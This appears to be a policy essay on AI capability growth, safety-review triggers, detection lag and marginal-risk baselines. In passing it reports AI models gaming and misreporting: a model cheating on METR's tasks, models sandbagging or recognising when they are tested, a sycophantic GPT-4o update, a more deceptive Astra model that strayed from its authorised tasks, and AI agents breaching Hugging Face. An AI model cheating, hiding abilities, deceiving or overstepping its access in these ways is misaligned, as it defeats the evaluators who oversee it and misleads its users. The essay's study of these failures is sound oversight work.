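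*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on an all-or-nothing measure but smoothly on a finer one. The answer matters little for judging danger. An attacker usually gains nothing from a program that almost works, so the all-or-nothing measure may be the right one even though it produces a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a measure's relevance to mastering the task matters, as well as its mathematical form. Where a finer measure rises smoothly, testers can use it to forecast a jump before the all-or-nothing score moves.

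### METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known record of how the length of tasks AI can do has grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model takes.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, the curve is

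$$\log\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

METR estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the results. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. METR also calculates an 80% horizon from the same curve.

The curve describes the results but does not explain them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a set of mathematical programming problems to compare it with a curve in which success declines exponentially with the time a problem takes humans, as the formula $p^n$ implies. The two curves produced similar model rankings and horizons, so the comparison does not show which is closer to how models fail.

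Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
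| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Over several years the trend is smooth but has become steeper. In January 2026 METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March changed the figure since 2023 to about 129 days.

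The data are too noisy to show whether there are jumps from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But as Lee pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the confidence interval was so wide that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit on its horizon.

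The problem has since worsened. Only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable. In June it could not give a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert reports that the horizon came to about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR publication, concluded in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

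Some apparent jumps may come from the timing of releases, because the public sees only the models a company releases, while its staff also see the gradual progress in between. METR spent August to October 2026 examining unpublished data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index behind this figure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the gain. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. When the unreleased models are included, a single step no longer explains the data, and progress seems to be speeding up.

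Equal steps on METR's scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Among longer tasks, difficulty may also level off or rise sharply in places nobody has found yet. The overall trend still holds. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability directly, after rescaling, it almost matched METR's original horizons.

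METR's figures also give a rough idea of how long a change in reliability takes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. GPT-5.2, released that December, had an 80% chance at about the same length. The best models therefore took roughly ten months to go from 50% to 80%, which is slower than "sudden" suggests but fast enough to happen within a few upgrades. The formula $p^n$ predicts a faster change, with a 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon. In the table it is four to ten times as long, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so average success over many tasks changes more gradually than success at any one of them.

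AI's performance on practical work may change more slowly still. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. Naam found that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability in work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. An attack on a real organisation is probably closer to this kind of work than to a benchmark task, though an attacker can often tolerate more failures than an employee can.

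Experts can underestimate progress even when the trend is well known. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low estimate of 15 hours and a high estimate of 40. She had started from the long-run trend and allowed for some acceleration. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that exact figure literally, but she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. In April the early version of Mythos Preview passed her low estimate for December.

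## When an upgrade triggers a new safety review

If an ability can go from rare to reliable within a few upgrades, a developer that waits too long to test again may miss the change. AI companies and lawmakers have set rules for when an upgrade requires a new review. Early rules used numerical thresholds, such as a fourfold increase in computation. Most current ones use words like "significantly" and leave the developer to judge whether an upgrade qualifies.

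### The companies' rules

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It also required one after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. This second condition covered changes that are hard to express as computation.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains neither condition. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. The report covers every publicly available model and some that only employees use. Between reports, the company must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it must publish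 the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model's risks significantly exceed those of the models already analysed.

Under this rule, a series of small releases that Anthropic has not analysed does not change the point of comparison. But an analysis in a system card does, and system cards come out with new models. Even if a card's analysis is thin, Anthropic will compare the next model with the one the card describes.

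OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include every leading model that OpenAI plans to release and any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. It lists incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI runs automated tests on each model that qualifies and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for slower assessments by human experts.

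The word "unexpectedly" is awkward because no one can be surprised by an update until someone measures it. A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned from one below OpenAI's High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model several times, its last full finding about that model may be several versions old. The framework handles new features better. Giving an agent access to payments does not change its test scores, but it can count as a change in deployment that makes the old safety report outdated.

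OpenAI has since changed its practice. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. These reviews depend on who will use the model rather than on how much it has improved.

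Google DeepMind has also moved from numerical triggers to judgement. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new leading model, and another for a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that nine covered the timing or frequency of tests.

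### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a passage telling companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Companies that sign the code also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable.

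The company must revise this report when it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. OpenAI sets out how it complies in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will also consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

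On paper this is the broadest trigger, because it depends on whether the old reasoning still applies and not on the size of the latest upgrade. It also covers most of the ways a service can become more capable without new weights. However, the company is the first to judge whether its own reasoning still applies.

These rules mostly don't cover changes made by other companies. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, a business that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so hardly any customer who does it will reach that threshold.

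Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to a report in The Next Web that month, it can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore force a decision about a service already in use if it learns of the upgrade and chooses to act.

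California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report when it deploys a new leading model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define how much modification is substantial, but it requires each developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides.

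The Californian law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Small upgrades can therefore add up to bring a model under the law, but the total doesn't determine when a developer has to test the model again.

### How small steps add up

Suppose that a developer makes five upgrades, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.5, and that its policy requires a full test after a fourfold increase. The result depends on which earlier model it uses for comparison:

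| Upgrade | Increase since last release | Increase since last full test | Increase since first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 (full test) | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 |

A developer who compares each model with the last release never has to run a full test, although effective compute has risen 7.6-fold. If it counts from the last full test, the fourth upgrade meets the trigger. In general, if each upgrade multiplies effective compute by $g$ and the trigger is $T$, the developer has to test after

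$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln T}{\ln g} \right\rceil$$

upgrades, where the brackets mean rounding up. For upgrades of 10% and a fourfold trigger, $n$ is 15, so the developer could release 14 versions without a full test. Whether that is safe depends on how steeply the danger rises within a fourfold increase, and the trigger itself gives no information about this.

Anthropic's 2024 rule set how often the company would carry out comprehensive assessments, so the natural reading was that upgrades should be counted from the last assessment. A harder problem was that the rule used computation as its unit, which is a poor measure of upgrades such as better tools and prompts. Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues studied might each exceed a fourfold trigger on their own, if the developer could measure them properly.

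OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it proposed an industry standard. Its leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The main measure would be *perplexity* (how well a model predicts text), alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. An upgrade like o3-pro, which let an existing model think for longer, would not change the model's perplexity.

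### How detection falls behind

Tests can miss dangerous abilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late testers are likely to notice a danger. The model places all dangerous abilities on a single scale. The true level of the most dangerous system at time $t$ is $y_t$, and the testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level any test has detected. The model assumes that tests can miss an ability but never report one that is absent, so the estimate cannot be too high.

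The quality of testing varies along the scale. Bova and his co-authors describe it with a function $r(y)$, the *test sensitivity*, which is high at levels where testers have many good tests. If the danger threshold is $y^*$ and the system has passed it, the chance that testers have noticed is

$$P(\text{noticed}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. Just after the system crosses the threshold, that range is very small, so the chance of noticing starts near zero even when the tests are good. If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the estimate ends up an average of $1/k$ below the true level.

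In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances by one level per period. Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with testing a quarter as sensitive. They then suppose that evaluators run out of money to design tests for the worst dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 before the drop:

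| Testing | Chance of never noticing | Average delay when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | almost zero | 0.5 periods |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | about 10% | just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | about 40% | 1.27 periods |

The delay in the last row looks better than the one in the second only because it excludes the many cases in which testers never notice the crossing. If the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, testers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, even with strong tests for lesser dangers. Testing only for extreme dangers, however, makes the estimate far too low as the system approaches the threshold. The paper recommends dividing the effort between tests near the current level and tests for much more severe dangers.

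In the model, small steps also give testers a chance to notice a danger earlier, as long as someone tests after each step. Suppose a system starts at level 4.9 and testers use the weak tests, with a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout. If the system advances one level at a time, the chance that testers have noticed the crossing is 36% after the first step, 61% after the second and 77% after the third. If it advances three levels in one jump, the chance is also 77%, but testers have had no earlier opportunity to notice. A review trigger that lets the first two steps through untested removes those earlier opportunities too.

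Large steps also leave evaluators less time to build tests for the next level, which the paper attributes to fast progress and growing investment in AI. If sensitivity is only 0.1 at levels above 6, the chance of noticing after the jump falls from 77% to 50%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of a real set of tests. The single scale is also a strong simplification, because an attack may need several abilities that are harmless separately. But the central result does not depend on the exact numbers. Unless the tests are perfect, testers will on average notice a dangerous ability some time after it arrives, so a threshold set exactly where the danger begins is too high.

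Tests are also less informative if the model recognises them, because it may then hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome deliberate underperformance, which it calls *sandbagging*, or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. In the formal model, halving a sensitivity of 0.5 would raise the chance of never noticing from 8% to 29%.

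### An update that passed its review

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, describes what went wrong.

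The update combined several changes that had each seemed useful alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI did review the update. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease.

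Afterwards the company said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if its metrics looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, run a trial period with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It concluded that it should not regard any release to so many people as small.

A stricter review trigger would not have prevented this failure, since the review took place and looked for the wrong things.

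### A version that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

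OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence against the premise that no step ever forces a decision. The version number suggests a modest upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, yet OpenAI tested the model and found it inadequate. But OpenAI had already strengthened its requirements because its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. The tests also concerned the model's conduct, so the case does not show that OpenAI would have noticed a gradual rise in dangerous ability. And GPT-6.1 Astra was a new model with its own name, which is easier to single out for review than a silent change to an existing service.

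### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation has much stricter rules about modifications than AI does, but an important change still escaped proper review. When Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737, it added a software function called MCAS that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS could tilt it by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and acted only at high speed when two kinds of measurement both indicated a problem.

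After test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor could now activate it, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had submitted to the Federal Aviation Administration still gave the old limit. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that some of the regulator's test pilots and engineers had known of the change, but key certification engineers had not. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

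The approval of Boeing's change relied on a document about an earlier version of the system. An AI company runs the same risk when it gives a model new tools but keeps relying on a system card written before the model had them. Boeing's change was one large revision, however, so it is not an example of small changes accumulating.

### Better triggers

The simplest fix is to measure changes from the last full test instead of the last release. This is easy to adopt and keeps small upgrades from adding up to a large change without triggering a review. A stricter version uses a fixed baseline. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future leading model that clearly exceeded that one, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). A fixed baseline can't drift upwards, but as models improve, almost every new one will exceed it and need an assessment.

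A developer could also run quick automated tests on every update and compare the scores with fixed warning levels, so it would not have to judge how large each update is. OpenAI already has such tests for the models its framework covers, so it would mainly need to use them more widely. But automated tests only approximate the abilities that matter, and experts would still need to do slower work when scores fall just below a warning level.

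Reviews at fixed dates catch changes that no one has managed to measure, but they work less well if progress accelerates. Anthropic's policy gives a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, effective compute grows threefold between six-monthly reviews, and a fourfold trigger would require a test about every seven and a half months. If progress became twice as fast, as the policy defines it, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. It would then grow ninefold between six-monthly reviews, while the fourfold trigger would require a test in under four months. A rule that requires a review at the fixed date or the compute trigger, whichever comes first, as Anthropic's did in 2024, protects against both unmeasured changes and sudden acceleration.

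Fixed dates can also produce worse tests. Anthropic's original policy required testing every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. It said the extra days had improved its *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and that it had lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. In the formal model's terms, frequent testing is of little use if haste makes each test less sensitive.

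Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a continuous estimate of risk, and they can reveal problems unrelated to a new model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report disclosed that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from the company's February report. The headline said the filters were off for 11 months. A review of each new model might never have found this, but the earlier Risk Report had not found it either.

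The same report raised one of its risk levels, for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents involving Anthropic's models. A yes-or-no threshold would not record such a gradual shift. But a new estimate does not by itself stop anything, and Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company could report an unacceptably high level of risk across the industry and still decide to proceed.

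OpenAI has begun to move its reviews earlier, before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The proposal is based on the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls it an aspiration and doubts that the argument can be as rigorous for AI.

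Such reviews slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability had made stronger safeguards urgent. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. A company that fears falling behind its competitors has a reason to set criteria that rarely trigger a review.

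Staged permission reverses the usual order by requiring a system to qualify for each reduction in supervision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments from a short list. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient. After that, the doctor checks only a weekly sample.

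The number of cases limits what such stages can prove. If a doctor finds no serious error in $n$ independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A perfect record would put the rate below about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Those error bounds may be low enough for acne cream, but they are far too high to rule out an error that happens once in a million conversations, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would make many times a day.

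Each stage also provides evidence only about the version that the doctor supervised. If the company replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, a weekly sample could take a long time to reveal that the new model was worse. A substantial upgrade would have to send the system back to an earlier stage for staged permission to work on a service that keeps changing, and someone would again have to decide which upgrades are substantial.

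## What each new model's risk is measured against

After a safety review shows what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision often depends on what they compare the risk with. A developer that compares each model with the last one, or with the riskiest model on the market, can approve every release and still reach a level of risk it would have refused at the start.

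### Absolute and marginal risk

*Absolute risk* is the total risk once a model is in use. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen *baseline*. Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack was 1% before modern AI, and existing models have raised it to 3%. A new model, slightly more capable than any of them, would raise it to 3.2%. The new model adds 0.2 percentage points if the baseline is today's world, but it might add 2.2 points if the baseline is a world without modern AI, because it can do by itself everything the older models could do.

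*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), gives four examples of possible baselines. Testers can compare a model with people doing the same task, or with the world at an earlier date, such as 2023. They can also compare it with the developer's previous model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, or with a competitor's model. The first two baselines stay roughly fixed as AI improves, but the models used for the other two keep getting more capable.

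### How small allowances add up

Suppose a developer may release any model that is at most 10% riskier than the one before. If the first model has risk $R_0$ and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after $n$ releases is

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^n.$$

Twelve releases multiply the risk by about 3.1. Smaller steps do not help, since 24 releases at 5% each multiply it by 3.2. The growth is much faster if several developers take turns and each compares its new model with the riskiest one already on the market:

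| Releases per developer | One developer | Three developers taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times the starting risk | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 8 | 2.1 times | 9.8 times |
| 12 | 3.1 times | 31 times |

Every release in the table passes the 10% test. If the developers had to stay within 10% of the first model instead, only the first release would pass, unless they improved their safeguards.

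Real developers don't have to use the whole allowance, and safeguards often improve. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk to within 10%, and safety frameworks use words such as "small" or "meaningfully" rather than percentages. But risk can still accumulate under vague limits, and the vagueness makes the accumulation harder to notice.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' frameworks and found that developers were inconsistent about specifying which baseline they used. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga warned that if developers moved towards post-AI baselines, each model could look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. They recommended that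 developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this problem "risk creep" in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

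### Why developers use marginal risk

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so developers can't use past cases to estimate how likely their model is to cause one. But researchers can give one group of people the model and another group only a search engine, and measure how much further the first group gets with a dangerous task. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* for a similar comparison when an organisation wants to replace an existing process with AI, because the correct answers needed to work out how often either system fails may arrive late, cost too much or never become known.

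A comparison can also show when a safeguard achieves nothing. If two models are equally able to help with an attack and only one refuses, the attacker can use the other. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum notes another weakness of a fixed standard, which is that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

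Anthropic has argued that excessive caution by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company wrote in the July 2026 version of its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

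These are good reasons to measure marginal risk when deciding whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile, but they don't establish whether the total risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, a new model that adds 0.2 points may make little difference to a 3% risk of attack, but someone still has to decide whether to accept that 3%.

### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, lists new versions from four of those six companies in 2026.

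| Company | Comparison that the brief found | Framework since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Rewritten in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Same version still the latest in September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if public models of similar ability have weaker security | New version in 2026 |
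| Meta | Treats a risk as critical only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model" | New version in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download | New version in 2026 |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | No newer version by September 2026 |

If two companies had equally dangerous models, Meta's 2025 definition, read literally, would count neither as critical, because an attacker without access to one could still carry out the threat with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

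OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, it promised to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed before adjusting its requirements. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The framework adds that OpenAI would share information to support the claim about its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

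Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because it lets outsiders challenge an adjustment that OpenAI could otherwise make quietly. The promise to stay more careful than the competitor is weaker. It stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but if the least careful developer drops its safeguards further, OpenAI's minimum falls too. OpenAI also compares itself with other companies in its ordinary reviews. A passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the baseline risk from competitors' deployments among the information reviewers consider.

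Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its first policy, in September 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. Anthropic argued that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. The policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic added the broader clause in the table, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to keep its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's and to press the US government for regulation.

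In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Its policy now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has promised to stay closer to the stricter industry recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, so measuring its risk against theirs can also raise its standards.

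Unlike the older policies, the newer one requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. The procedure sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

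Williams and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as allowing companies to compare a model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. It is less clear whether companies may do the same when deciding how to prevent harmful use.

### What a company would have to verify

To justify lowering its safeguards, a company would have to show that the other model has crossed a capability threshold, that that model's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that no company had explained in its framework how it would show this.

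Developers struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, they may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders cannot detect all of them from a model's answers. Companies can partly address these problems by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but this requires both companies to cooperate.

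The errors that matter most all favour weaker safeguards. A company that overestimates a rival's capability, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will conclude that its own precautions are pointless. Competition gives it a reason to make these mistakes. Even an unbiased company that got each of the three judgements right 80% of the time would get all three right only about half the time, if its errors were independent.

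Whether the total risk would stay level depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say it would do so only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, for example, or find a downloadable model too difficult to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone.

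Accidents depend more directly on the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a second company relaxes its precautions to match, more people will receive such advice, even though the first chatbot was already giving it. Risk also adds up across models that might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second model with an independent 1% chance raises the total chance to just under 2%.

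Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could then decline. In a "race to the bottom", one developer abandons a safeguard and its competitors quickly follow to keep up. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, many companies each make a small reduction that looks reasonable by itself, and nobody notices the total reduction. They consider both plausible, especially if no regulator monitors the total. A sudden race would at least be easy to notice, and might provoke a public reaction while there was still time to reverse it.

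### The third developer

An example from an online debate in 2026 shows how misleading a marginal figure can be when the total risk is high. Suppose three companies each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and whichever does so first determines what happens to everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. With $n$ such companies, the chance of catastrophe is

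$$R_n = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^n).$$

| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

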